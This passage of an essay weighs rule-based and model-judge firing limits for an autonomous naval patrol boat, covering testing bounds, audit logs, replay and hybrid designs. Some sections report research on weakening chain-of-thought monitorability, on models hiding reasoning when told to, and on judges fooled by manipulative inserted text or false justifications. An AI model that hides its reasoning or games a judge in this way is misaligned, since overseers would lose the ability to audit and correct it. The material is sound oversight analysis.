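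People can also question the description they receive. Rogers could have asked his crew to check the altitude again, although he had little time while under attack. A model that can output only "block" or "allow" has to decide from the description it is given. Designers can add a third output that requests another radar sweep or a closer camera pass, and have the boat hold fire until the new data arrive.

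## Testing a limit before use and auditing it afterwards

A navy needs evidence that the limit works before it arms its boats, and after a shot it needs to find out whether the boat stayed within the limit. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides the oversight of AI systems into audits before deployment, monitoring in use and investigation after incidents. On the patrol, the limit itself serves as the monitoring. The audit and the investigation depend heavily on the limit's form, because testers can check every case under a short rule but can only sample a trained model's behaviour.

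### Checking every case

The longer draft of the line rule depends on four facts while its permission to fire is in force:

- whether the shot could land north of the line
- whether the boat knows its position to within 50 metres
- whether the patrol commander has ordered a shot at this target within the past ten minutes
- whether the boat is defending a crewed ship against a missile

Each of the four facts is either true or false, so there are 16 combinations. A tester can list them all with the right answer beside each, then run the code on the whole list in less than a second. The boat should hold fire in exactly three combinations, those with no order and no missile where the shot could land north, the position is unknown, or both. If the code gives the right answer in all 16, and nothing else affects the result, such as a value left in memory from the previous shot, no further test of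 its logic can find a mistake.

Writing out the cases also tests the draft. Adding the expiry date as a fifth fact doubles the list to 32 cases. In one of the new cases, the date has passed, nobody has given an order and a missile is approaching the crewed ship. The draft ranks missile defence above the rule, but it also ends "all permission to fire without an order" on 30 June. The drafter probably never thought about this case, and the programmer would have had to guess which provision applied.

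Each further fact doubles the list of combinations. With 30 facts the list has about a billion, which a computer can still run, but nobody could write down the right answer for each by hand. Testers would then use software that proves general statements about the code, for instance that the boat never fires north without an order except in missile defence.

The complete check covers only what the code does with the data it receives. If the navigation system reports a position that is 400 metres out and gives its error as 10 metres, the code will correctly apply the rule to a false position. Testers can only sample sensor errors, but they can do so without waiting for a confrontation, by comparing the boat's reported position with a surveyed marker or jamming the signal themselves to see what happens.

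The check also does not show how often the rule misses an escalation. The navy could learn that only by having the panel judge a sample of real proposals, which is also how it would measure a model judge.

### Three thousand cases without a miss

A model judge bases its verdict on images, tracks and text, and nobody can list all the forms these might take. Suppose that it misses an unknown share *p* of escalatory cases. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, since a judge with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to produce a clean run:

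(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The navy therefore needs about 3,000 escalatory cases without a miss to show that the judge misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. The patrol produces 100 such cases a year, so this would take 30 years. A single miss would raise the upper bound on the miss rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of escalatory cases, and extend the wait to 47 years. The 900 harmless proposals a year don't count towards the total because they contain no escalation to miss.

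The navy could get fairly good evidence that the judge is better than the line rule much sooner than evidence that it almost never misses, which would take decades. In the earlier comparison, the judge was the better choice if it missed no more than 28 of every 100 escalatory shots. The patrol would produce the first 30 such shots in under four months. If the judge missed 3 of them, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 24 per cent, which is below that threshold.

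The navy can collect these cases without letting the judge control a gun. For a few months, officers decide every shot while the judge only records what it would have decided. Ten patrols would gather 3,000 escalatory cases in three years instead of 30 years. But the cases must be independent. If testers cut 3,000 clips from 300 encounters, the judge will probably get all the clips from one encounter right or all of them wrong. The evidence may then be worth little more than 300 cases, which gives a limit of 1 per cent.

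### What a simulator can replace

A simulator can run 3,000 escalatory encounters overnight, including some too risky for a navy to stage. The 3/*n* limit then holds for encounters like the simulated ones. Let *u* be the share of real escalatory encounters that resemble nothing in the simulator. Running more simulations does not reduce *u*. If the judge misses at most 0.1 per cent of the familiar encounters but could miss every unfamiliar one, its real miss rate could be as high as 0.001(1 − *u*) + *u*. If *u* is 2 per cent, that is about 2.1 per cent, or 21 times the 0.1 per cent limit from simulation.

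To find out how much the simulator leaves out, the navy has to compare it with real encounters at sea. It could rebuild recorded encounters in the simulator and check whether the judge gives each copy the same score as the original. Large differences would show that the judge's scores depend on something the simulator gets wrong, such as the way spray looks on a camera.

Retraining weakens the evidence further because the old model produced the clean cases. The new model may be better on average but worse at recognising coastguard cutters. The old cases are easy to rerun, but they are no longer a fair test once the developers have used them to improve the model. The navy should keep a set of cases that the contractor never sees, and replace it from time to time.

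The limit applies to an average over encounters as they happened to occur, so it may not hold against an opponent who adapts. Suppose the judge always misses a manoeuvre that makes up 1 in 1,000 escalatory encounters. A sample of 3,000 such encounters has a 5 per cent chance of not including the manoeuvre, but an opponent who discovers it can use it in every encounter. The navy should also employ people to try to defeat the judge. If they fail for a month, that shows how hard the judge is for that team to defeat, but it does not give a miss rate.

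### Is a model-applied standard untestable?

A standard is hard to test once a model applies it, though not necessarily impossible. No list of cases is complete, people sometimes dispute the right answer, and a real opponent will not behave like the one in the test cases.

Testing without a complete list of cases is common. Factories test shells by firing a sample, and navies trust captains who have not been tested on 3,000 confrontations. Disputed answers are a harder problem, because the patrol's tests rely on a panel of officers as the "oracle", the software testers' term for whatever supplies the right answer. Testers can still count how often the panel splits and check that the judge gives those shots a middle score, so that the boat holds fire.

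The conclusion holds for very low miss rates against an opponent who adapts, because no practical amount of testing can establish them in advance. This strengthens the case for a deliberately over-inclusive rule. It doesn't strengthen the case for the current line rule, because four months of recorded verdicts could show that the judge misses fewer escalations than that rule does.

### What 240 military testing practices assume

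Military testers face the same problem with AI systems that do much more than judge single shots. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing methods can support such promises. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, held a dozen expert interviews and worked out what the practices take for granted. They found eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken. (An agent here is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and often memory.)

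| What testers assume | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each | It builds new actions from its tools, and similar-looking ones can have very different effects |
| They know what the inputs will be | It chooses its own sources during the mission |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | It can gain tools and partner agents after certification |
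| Repeated trials are independent and the process is stable | Each step feeds the next, so small variations build up |
| Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | Its memory changes its behaviour under the same software version |
| The objective is fixed | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | One agent's output becomes another's input |
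| A human can supervise it | It may be too fast, opaque or changeable to follow |

The fourth assumption underlies the 3/*n* calculation. The fifth is easy to overlook. In one of the review's scenarios, a system maintains a picture of nearby ships and passes it, along with its own inferences, from one watch to the next. Its behaviour changes as the inferences accumulate, but the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a retest.

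Richard and colleagues conclude that the weak point is the argument connecting test results to behaviour in the field. A system can pass every required test and still give little reason to expect the same behaviour on a mission. They base this mainly on reasoning about how agents differ from older systems, not on experiments of their own. Classified programmes may already have better methods than the public documents describe.

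The review excludes narrow rule-based systems and generative models that answer once and retain nothing. A judge that takes a fixed description, returns a verdict and stores nothing is similar to those generative models, although the boat's planner is probably an agent. The navy can keep its test evidence valid by keeping the judge that simple. If the judge can store earlier encounters or query other boats, its verdicts may improve, but the old tests will no longer describe the system in use. Even the ability to request another radar sweep gives a judge some control over its own inputs.

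Richard and colleagues think the evidence cannot support broad claims that agents are safe, but that narrower claims remain possible if the methods mature. Testers might show that an agent is reliable in a stated role under stated conditions, much as developers of self-driving cars declare the roads and weather a car is designed for. They might also judge the whole sequence of steps as well as the final answer, and measure how much the results vary from run to run. The comparison with cars is imperfect because a military adversary may deliberately look for conditions the declaration doesn't cover.

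Executable constraints are precise rules that software checks before an action takes effect. In one design, engineers prove mathematically before deployment that a policy has the required properties, so during the mission the software only has to compare each proposed action with the policy. On the patrol boat, the enforcer between the planner and the gun makes this comparison, and the list of 16 cases is a small version of the proof. A goal in ordinary language, such as avoiding serious escalation, is too vague for such a proof. Constraints can therefore keep a boat south of a line or stop its gun from firing after a deadline, but they cannot establish that the boat has applied the standard well.

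Richard and colleagues would use model judges to explore problems and sort cases, but not to certify a system. In one experiment their review cites, researchers raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent by changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions. Richard and colleagues also recommend giving test evidence an expiry condition and an owner. For the patrol, the results might expire at each retraining or whenever the other side introduces a new type of vessel, and a named officer would have to decide whether the boats may keep firing in the meantime.

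### Four measurements for a model judge

A single accuracy figure can hide the weakness that an opponent will exploit. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes measuring four things about a language model used as a judge: its accuracy, whether that accuracy survives rewording of the input, whether it survives deliberate manipulation, and whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right (calibration). The model decides whether each of 168 invented cryptoasset advertisements meets one of two British financial standards: the rule that advertisements must be "fair, clear and not misleading", or the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers.

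An open-weight model with 120 billion parameters was the strongest judge on ordinary advertisements, with 96 per cent accuracy on the first standard and 74 per cent on the Consumer Duty. Sarkar then added reassuring statements to advertisements that broke the standards, such as a claim that the client could absorb a total loss, without changing their substance. Accuracy on the Consumer Duty fell to 27 per cent, but accuracy on the first standard was still 92 per cent. Sarkar attributes the difference to the kind of evidence used to judge each standard. The judge's examples for the Consumer Duty included short factual statements, which are easy to copy into a bad advertisement, whereas the first standard depends on the overall impression.

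The judge's raw confidence was also unreliable. It differed from the true success rate by 22 to 27 percentage points on average. A standard correction, fitted on 20 scenarios, reduced the gap to 4 to 10 points. The boats' cut-off treats a score as a probability, so an error of 22 points would make it nearly meaningless.

There were only 28 manipulated advertisements across the two standards, so one verdict changes a score by about seven points. Sarkar alone set the labels, and the model that wrote the advertisements came from the same family as the judge. On the manipulated Consumer Duty cases, a second judge from another family agreed with the first barely more often than chance would predict. Sarkar takes this as a sign that the weakness is in the model, not the test material, but it could also mean that the right answers were less clear than the labels suggest.

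Sarkar also tried a method that used less computing, in which software counted keywords and ran the model only when the count was inconclusive. Under the first standard, it got every manipulated advertisement wrong. The inserted phrases made the count appear conclusive, so the software never ran the model, which would have been right most of the time. A navy that saves computing time by screening shots with a simple filter could build the same weakness into its boats.

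On 7 to 16 per cent of the ordinary advertisements, the judge returned an answer that the software could not read, and the accuracy figures leave those cases out. A boat that receives such an answer should hold fire. If this happened on 10 per cent of the patrol's proposals, officers would receive about 86 proposals a year on top of the 135 the judge already sends them.

### What the log must hold

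Once the boats are at sea, the evidence comes from their logs. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish auditability from explainability, since reviewers can audit a system without understanding how it works inside. Reviewers do need documentation, data they can trace to its source and access to the logs. The EU's AI Act requires documentation and logs for high-risk systems but exempts purely military ones. Verma and colleagues add that outsiders trust internal audits less, and those may be the only kind a navy allows.

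For each proposed shot, the boat needs to record the following:

| Record | Line rule | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the system saw them | The four facts and the readings behind them | The whole description, with images |
| Version | Code and coordinates | Model, instructions, cut-off and random settings |
| Verdict | Fire or hold, and which facts decided it | Fire or hold, and the score |
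| Human order | Who gave it, for which target, and when | The same |
| Replay | Gives the same answer every time | May give different answers |

An audit has to use the inputs the system used at the time. Reviewers may later establish that eight people were aboard a vessel, but if the boat's log shows none, the mistake was in the camera software, and the judge may have decided correctly given that input. The inquiry into the *Vincennes* could separate faulty input from faulty decisions because it had the ship's tapes.

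To replay a decision under the line rule, reviewers run the logged facts through the logged version of the code. If the verdict differs from the original, the record is incomplete, the equipment failed or someone altered the log. Replay is harder with language models because, as Richard and colleagues note, repeated runs can differ even under settings users expect to give identical results.

Suppose a boat fired on a vessel and reviewers replay the decision 1,000 times. If the judge allows the shot in 300 of the replays, the original verdict was within its normal variation, and the boat should probably have treated such an unstable case as unknown. If the judge blocks the shot every time, the 3/*n* calculation puts the chance of it allowing the shot at no more than 0.3 per cent. Reviewers should then check for errors in the record before attributing the original verdict to chance. Engineers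 can remove much of the variation by fixing the random settings and using the same hardware, which is worth some loss of speed.

The review panel also has to choose which proposals to examine. In the illustrative year, the model judge blocks 135 proposals, all of which officers see anyway, and allows 865, including 10 escalations it should have blocked. If the panel reviews a random 100 of the allowed proposals, it has a 29 per cent chance of finding none of the 10. It would do better to review all 865, which is fewer than three a day, or at least to start with those that scored just below the cut-off. It should not wait for the other side to complain, because an opponent may let one provocation pass and respond to the next.

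The log must also survive if the boat is sunk or captured, so the boat should transmit its records whenever it has a link. The navy can chain the entries cryptographically to make any later change detectable.

### Written reasons and actual causes

A judge's written reasons may help a reviewer less than they seem to, because the model generates them too and its verdict may have had another cause. The log might show that the judge held fire because the vessel had a crew, and a reviewer can agree or disagree with that reason without knowing whether it led to the verdict. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that this can be a problem even with models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

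The problem seems to be growing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's pre-release tests of leading models that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One test measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

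AISI also explicitly told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI studied the same two abilities in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) and expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, although it calls both abilities imperfect proxies.

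A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything can presumably judge a shot that way too, so its printed reasons may not have affected its verdict. A model small enough to run on a boat may depend more on written steps. The navy can test this by running the judge on the same cases with and without written reasoning. If the verdicts hardly change, the written reasoning probably doesn't produce them.

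Replaying a decision gives reviewers better evidence of what caused it than the stated reasons do. They can change one fact in the description and run the judge again. Suppose the judge blocked a shot with a score of 0.42, and the stated reason was the vessel's crew. If removing the crew from the description only lowers the score to 0.41, the crew had little effect. If the score falls to 0.05, the stated reason was probably a real one. Facts can also affect the score in combination, so reviewers sometimes need to change two at once, such as the crew and the flag.

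Sarkar built an assessor that makes this kind of test exact. It scores a text by its similarity to stored examples of good and bad conduct, so software can remove any example and recalculate the score. Removing the example that had contributed most changed the score ten times as much as removing one at random. But the simple text-matching methods it uses were right only 50 to 54 per cent of the time on ordinary advertisements. For now, a navy that required exact explanations of this kind might get them for verdicts little better than chance.

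### Whether a decision follows from the text

Reviewers also need to decide what counts as a wrong verdict. Comparing the judge with officers' past decisions is the obvious method, but it can count acceptable verdicts as errors because a standard may allow more than one answer. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, studied this problem at Reddit, where both work, using more than 193,000 moderation decisions by a model. When the model approves a post that human moderators removed, the usual measures count an error, even if the written rules support either decision.

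The audit tests whether a decision can be derived from the rules. An auditing model receives the post, the rules, any precedents and the proposed decision. Before grading the decision, it has to set out an argument, cite a rule and state whether the same rules could also support the opposite decision. It then grades the decision as robustly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible. The Defensibility Index is the share of decisions with either of the top two grades, with a target of at least 0.90. The Ambiguity Index is the share for which the rules could also support the opposite decision, with a target of at most 0.15.

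In a random sample of about 27,000 decisions, the model scored 45.7 per cent on F1, a measure of agreement that penalises both missed removals and wrong ones, but its Defensibility Index was 92.3 per cent. About four-fifths of the approvals counted as missed removals were defensible. In about 6 per cent of cases, the model and the moderators agreed on a decision that the rules did not support, which a test of agreement would have counted as a success.

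O'Herlihy and Català also measured the effect of more detailed rules by auditing 37,286 decisions from one large community, r/AskReddit, against three versions of its rules. With only the rules' titles, 18.2 per cent of decisions were ambiguous. Short descriptions reduced this to 8.8 per cent, and the full text, with examples and exceptions, to 7.4 per cent. The Defensibility Index barely changed, rising from 97.4 to 98.1 per cent. A navy could audit recorded shots in the same way, first against the bare phrase "serious escalation", then with a paragraph of explanation added, and then with worked examples. It could stop adding text when the ambiguity stops falling.

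The researchers then simulated automating only the communities that met both targets and sending the rest to human reviewers. This covered 78.6 per cent of decisions and reduced the indefensible share from 5.66 to 2.72 per cent, a fall of about 52 per cent, although the paper gives 64.9.

The measures depend on the auditing model's judgments. When 121 people rated 30 of the cases, their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.66, which is encouraging but a small check on such a large study. The auditor was also inconsistent on difficult cases. When the researchers ran 100 contested decisions 1,000 times each, it called 44 of them indefensible in between 10 and 90 per cent of the runs. They report that the reasoning changed but the actions never did. That stability may prove little, because the auditor receives each action as a fixed input.

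Manipulation was a problem here too. The researchers tested their defences on 77 decisions with false justifications and caught 54. The 23 they missed typically cited real rules but interpreted them too loosely, approving posts that should have been removed. The equivalent on the patrol would be a missed escalation with a plausible explanation in the log.

For a navy, the Ambiguity Index is probably the more useful of the two measures. Reddit can often accept either decision when both are defensible, because a moderator can restore or remove the post later. A boat should hold fire in such cases and ask for an order, so the index also gives a rough estimate of how many firing decisions officers will have to make.

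A high Defensibility Index is less reassuring for a weapon than for a moderator. Under the line rule, sinking the coastguard cutter south of the line is robustly defensible, so a fleet could score 100 per cent and still miss 30 escalations a year. The panel must therefore also review shots that complied with the rule.

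## Combining rules and standards in one limit

In the illustrative figures, the line rule misses 30 escalations a year and the model judge misses 10. Reviewers can check every decision under the rule, but nobody can promise that the judge will do as well next year. A navy can use both in a hybrid limit, which combines at least one rule with at least one standard. Whether this helps depends on which one takes precedence when they conflict.

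It is useful to compare hybrids on whether a reviewer can tell from the records if the boat kept the limit, and on what the limit still guarantees if the model judge fails completely and either allows or blocks every shot. The judge's average accuracy measures neither. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI systems that place orders, route vehicles or balance power grids. They argue that a good model is necessary but is not in itself evidence of safe operation, and that people also need clear decision rights and records that let them inspect what the system did.

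### A judge that may only add restraint

The navy can keep the line rule and let the model judge block shots that the rule allows. The boat then fires without an order only if both the rule and the judge allow it.

Suppose first that the rule and the judge make their errors independently. The rule allows 30 escalatory shots and the judge catches 90 per cent of those, so 3 get through. The rule also blocks 100 harmless shots, and the judge blocks 5 per cent of the other 800, for a total of 140 false blocks. Officers therefore receive 237 proposals a year, made up of the 140 false blocks and the 97 escalatory shots that the limit catches.

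If the judge breaks down and allows everything, the patrol misses 30 escalations, the same number as with the rule alone. If the judge blocks everything, all 1,000 proposals wait for an officer. The patrol then halts whenever events move faster than an officer can answer, but no boat fires on its own.

The figure of 30 protects the navy if the judge malfunctions, but a clever opponent can get around it by keeping every dangerous encounter on the side of the line where the rule isn't triggered. The judge is then the navy's only protection.

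The figure of 3 is less certain, because the judge's errors may be correlated with the rule's. Suppose that most of the escalatory cases in the judge's training were beyond the line, so that it learned to treat the near side as safe. All 10 of its misses could then be among the 30 shots that the rule allows, and the combined limit would miss as many as the judge alone. The relevant measure is therefore the judge's miss rate on the shots that the rule allows, which could be 33 per cent even if its overall rate is 10 per cent. The patrol produces only about 30 such shots a year, so measuring this rate will be slow.

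Reviewers can replay the rule's part of each decision exactly, but they may still disagree about whether the judge's score was right.

### A rule that the judge may waive

In the opposite arrangement, the rule blocks any shot across the line, but the judge may release one that looks harmless, such as a shot at a drifting mine. Lawyers call this a presumption, which holds until someone gives a good enough reason against it, or a rule with excuses, such as a speed limit that a driver is excused for breaking to rush a dying passenger to hospital. Sunstein's *Problems with Rules* includes both among the forms of law between strict rules and open discretion.

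Of the 70 escalatory shots that the rule blocks, the judge wrongly releases 7. Adding the 30 that the rule never blocked brings the total to 37 misses. The judge also releases 95 of the 100 harmless shots that the rule blocks, which leaves 5 false blocks. Because the judge can only remove blocks, even an excellent one can't reduce the misses below the rule's 30.

If the judge starts releasing everything, no limit is left and the patrol misses all 100 escalations. The planner or an opponent can get past the limit by fooling only the judge. If the judge stops granting waivers, the boats go back to the plain rule, with 30 misses and 100 false blocks. The design therefore fails safely when the judge is too strict, but for an escalation limit it matters more to fail safely when the judge is too lenient.

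A second rule that limits when the judge may waive the first can make waivers much safer. Suppose that 60 of the 100 false blocks, but only 2 of the 70 correct blocks, involve cold objects less than two metres long. If the judge may waive the rule only for these objects, it releases 57 of the 60 harmless shots when it works normally, which leaves 43 false blocks. If it fails and releases everything it can, the patrol misses 32 escalations, compared with 100 if waivers were unrestricted. Reviewers can also identify faults more easily, since any waiver for a longer or warmer object is a fault.

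### A number that decides who decides

From the early 2000s until 2018, American forces used a number to decide how senior the person approving an air strike had to be. By 2011 they called it the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV. If a strike was likely to kill more civilians than the cut-off, the strike commander had to appeal to a higher authority. That authority could be the regional commander, the defence secretary or even the president, according to Defense Daily, a trade newspaper that examined the practice in 2021.

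Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told the newspaper how the number came about. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. A lawyer at US Central Command in Florida forbade the shot because four unidentified people were with him. Gersten, who ran the Predator cell, was sure they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to set numbers in advance, mainly, in Gersten's account, to answer lawyers and others who second-guessed strikes. A general could then say "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in" and approve the strike.

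Critics worry that a threshold for expected civilian deaths, meant to determine who weighs the harm, can end up replacing that judgment. The law of war forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with its military advantage. Four deaths may be excessive if the target is unimportant, even if the threshold is six.

The evidence that this happened is mixed. In the campaign against Islamic State, Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for a cut-off of 15, and recalled that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". If so, asking Austin added a delay but no second judgment, although Gersten may have asked only when the case was strong. By contrast, WCCB Charlotte's *New War Rules Emphasize Need To Avoid Civilian Casualties* cites a senior official who said that commanders had used their wider authority only once in the past year.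 That authority let them approve strikes that might kill up to 10 civilians, where the earlier policy required an estimate of zero. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Gersten's hundred was a figure of speech. Chris Woods, who directs the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily that there is strong evidence that lower cut-offs lead to fewer civilian deaths, but gave no figures.

A cut-off also depends on the accuracy of the estimate that officers compare with it. Marc Garlasco, a former targeter who now advises the Dutch organisation PAX, said that nobody checks the estimates against actual deaths. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners had used old census figures. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know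 the civilians were there. Because nobody expected their deaths, no threshold could have sent the decision to someone more senior.

Official doctrine no longer includes the cut-off number for civilian deaths. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) set out the method for estimating collateral damage, along with procedures for a no-strike list, which is a plain rule. The next edition removed the cut-off, and a Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that the military had not found it "effective or useful". Garlasco said that it had been replaced by a wider programme that included training, special planning teams, casualty tracking and investigations. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch replied that without a number, or something like it, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. In 2021 the Pentagon was preparing a new policy on civilian harm,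 and it was still unclear whether the number would return.

For the patrol, the number could be the judge's score. The boat might decide for itself below 0.05, ask the duty officer between 0.05 and 0.5, and ask the fleet commander above that. A reviewer could easily confirm that each request went to the right person for its score. But if the judge scored every shot at zero, the boat would decide on all of them itself. Treating the number as permission is also more dangerous in software, because a commander told that four is below six can still hesitate, while code that permits every shot below a cut-off fires every time.

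Both problems are smaller if the number is used only to determine who decides. The line rule can still apply to shots with low scores, and the navy can base some of the routing on measured facts, such as how many shots the boats have fired that day. Reviewers can look for scores or casualty estimates that cluster just below a threshold, which would suggest that someone is adjusting them to avoid asking for permission.

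### A standard frozen into a list

Officers can also use a model before the boats sail, giving it the standard and a set of decided cases so that it can propose specific rules. They accept, change or reject each rule, then freeze the list. Ordinary code enforces the list at sea, so no model has to judge the shots. The rules change only when officers approve a new version, unlike the machine Casey and Niblett imagined, which keeps issuing new commands as circumstances change.

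*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure for contracts that govern AI agents. The drafter states in plain words what the contract should enforce, and a tool proposes clauses from a curated library. The parties or their lawyers review each proposal. The signed contract fixes the clauses they approve and records where each came from. When the agent acts, software evaluates only those clauses, so anyone with the records can reproduce the verdict.

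This is the easiest of the five designs to audit, and because no model is aboard, none can fail during the mission. Its weak point is the officers' review of the proposed rules. Suppose the model proposes 200 rules, 10 of them are bad and the officers catch 8. The remaining 2 apply to every boat, every day, until someone notices. Officers will probably catch fewer bad rules as they tire over a day of reviewing. Running the draft list on a year of recorded proposals that the model has not seen is a useful check, because it shows how many missed escalations and false blocks the list produces before a boat leaves harbour.

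Courts turn standards into lists too, and the U.S. Supreme Court has sometimes stopped them. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) examines these cases, including *Florida v. Harris* (2013). Police may search a car if there is a "fair probability" of finding contraband. Florida's highest court had held that a drug dog's alert was not enough by itself, and had listed the evidence the state must produce, such as the dog's training records, its field performance and its handler's experience. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "inflexible checklist" because, under it, strong evidence on one point could not make up for a gap on another.

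A frozen list for the patrol would have the same fault. It might let a boat shoot at an object beyond the line only after watching it drift for ten minutes. Even if the cameras identified the object beyond doubt as a mine after two minutes, the boat would still have to wait or ask. This is often tolerable for an escalation limit, since an officer can make the trade-off that the list doesn't allow.

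Coenen also shows that a ban on lists stops lower courts from experimenting with different ways of making the standard precise, so the Supreme Court can't learn from the results. The courts appear uniform because they all apply the same words, but they may not apply them in the same way. Similarly, if a navy orders every squadron to avoid "serious escalation" without further detail, one squadron may write its own checklist while another relies on its officers' instincts. The order should state whether squadrons may write such lists and who has to see them.

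### A list with a catch-all

Many laws name some forbidden acts and then add "and the like". *Catalogs* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2015) argues that this is a third kind of legal command, different from rules and standards. Its main example forbids leaving "an unattended dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked vehicle. This clause is stricter than a standard because a court cannot excuse someone who leaves a dog there, whatever the circumstances. It is also more open than a rule, since it may cover animals the legislature did not name, such as a rabbit or a hamster.

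The named examples limit which other animals a court can add to the law. An owner who leaves a pet alligator in the car does not break this law, because people do not ordinarily keep alligators at home for company as they do dogs and cats. The court may not extend the law to alligators on the ground that they suffer too. It has only what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called weak discretion, which here means determining whether people do in fact usually keep such an animal as a pet.

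The same reasoning can narrow a very broad word. American bankruptcy law does not release people from debts they incurred through fraud, embezzlement, larceny or "defalcation" as a trustee. Defalcation can mean any failure to meet an obligation, but in *Bullock v. BankChampaign* (2013) the Supreme Court read it in light of the words around it and limited it to conduct about as blameworthy as the other items on the list.

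For the patrol, the limit might read: *No firing without a human order at a warship, a coastguard vessel, a fisheries patrol boat or any similar vessel.* The boat applies the three named bans as rules, and a model judge decides only what counts as similar. This judge works like the one that may only add restraint, but it has an easier question to answer. Whether a customs launch resembles a coastguard vessel is much closer to a matter of fact than whether shooting at it would be a serious escalation. Officers should therefore agree on the answer more often, and testers can measure the judge against them more reliably.

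If the judge allows everything, the three named bans still apply, but they are only as reliable as the boat's ability to recognise the vessels they cover. Sensors cannot directly detect that a vessel is a coastguard cutter, for example. If the judge finds everything similar to the named vessels, the boat needs an order for every shot.

The catch-all also misses dangers of a different kind from those on the list. Suppose the other state marks its claim with an uncrewed buoy. Sinking the buoy could cause a crisis, but the catch-all would not cover it because a buoy is not similar to a patrol vessel. The drafter should therefore choose examples that share the feature that makes them dangerous. Adding "a boundary marker" to the list and ending with "or any other object through which a government exercises authority" would cover the buoy. However, the judge would then have a vaguer test to apply,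 so the limit would lose part of its advantage over a bare standard.

### What survives a failed judge

The table applies the two questions to each design. The counts are those of the patrol.

| Design | What reviewers can establish | If the model allows everything | If the model blocks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge may only add restraint | Whether the boat kept the rule, and what the judge answered | The rule holds, with 30 misses | Every shot waits for an officer |
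| Judge may waive the rule | Who released the shot, but not whether the waiver was right | No limit is left, with 100 misses | The plain rule applies |
| Number decides who decides | Whether the right person decided, given the estimate | The boat decides every shot | The most senior officer decides every shot |
| Frozen list | Whether the boat kept each rule | No effect at sea | No effect at sea |
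| List with a catch-all | Whether the boat kept the named bans, if it recognised the target | The named bans hold | Every shot waits for an officer |

A navy can combine a frozen list with a judge that may only add restraint. The list is easy to audit but does not cover situations its drafters did not foresee. The judge can respond to those situations without weakening the list. This is probably the best pairing for a limit meant mainly to prevent missed escalations, provided that the navy can tolerate the false blocks.

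### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues published the most detailed proposal of this kind in November 2026. Their drafting procedure is part of a larger scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), designed mainly for companies whose AI agents deal with one another. A registry ties each AI system to a legally responsible person or organisation, and digital legal documents set out what the system may do. Before each act that has legal consequences, a component called the legal interlock checks the act against those documents. It can allow the act, deny it, forward the question to a central system that holds the missing information, or escalate the question to a responsible human.

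The documents can contain both rules and standards. A deterministic clause always gives the same result for the same input. A clause in ordinary language can keep a standard such as reasonableness, and the two clauses need not mean the same thing. In one example, an agent that buys cinema tickets must act "as a good agent", and the deterministic clause paired with this duty requires it to call home for instructions five times a day and to buy nothing if nobody answers. The deterministic clause enforces one precaution that the parties have agreed on without defining a good agent, and a person or a court can apply the standard afterwards.

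The parties can also appoint a "semantic evaluator", which may be a human, a model or both, to judge whether an act meets the standard before the agent takes it. An act that satisfies the clause but appears to break the standard can then go to a human. Used this way, the evaluator can only add restraint. AULA would put the same restriction on a further model that learns from the responsible person's past decisions. That model could narrow the agent's authority or require another approval, but could never widen the authority.

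The scheme doesn't guarantee this arrangement everywhere. Where a standard has no deterministic clause beside it, the evaluator normally assesses it alone, and the parties choose how much weight to give its answer. A navy could therefore adopt AULA in full and still have a model applying a standard without such a clause, and it would have to read the clauses to find out.

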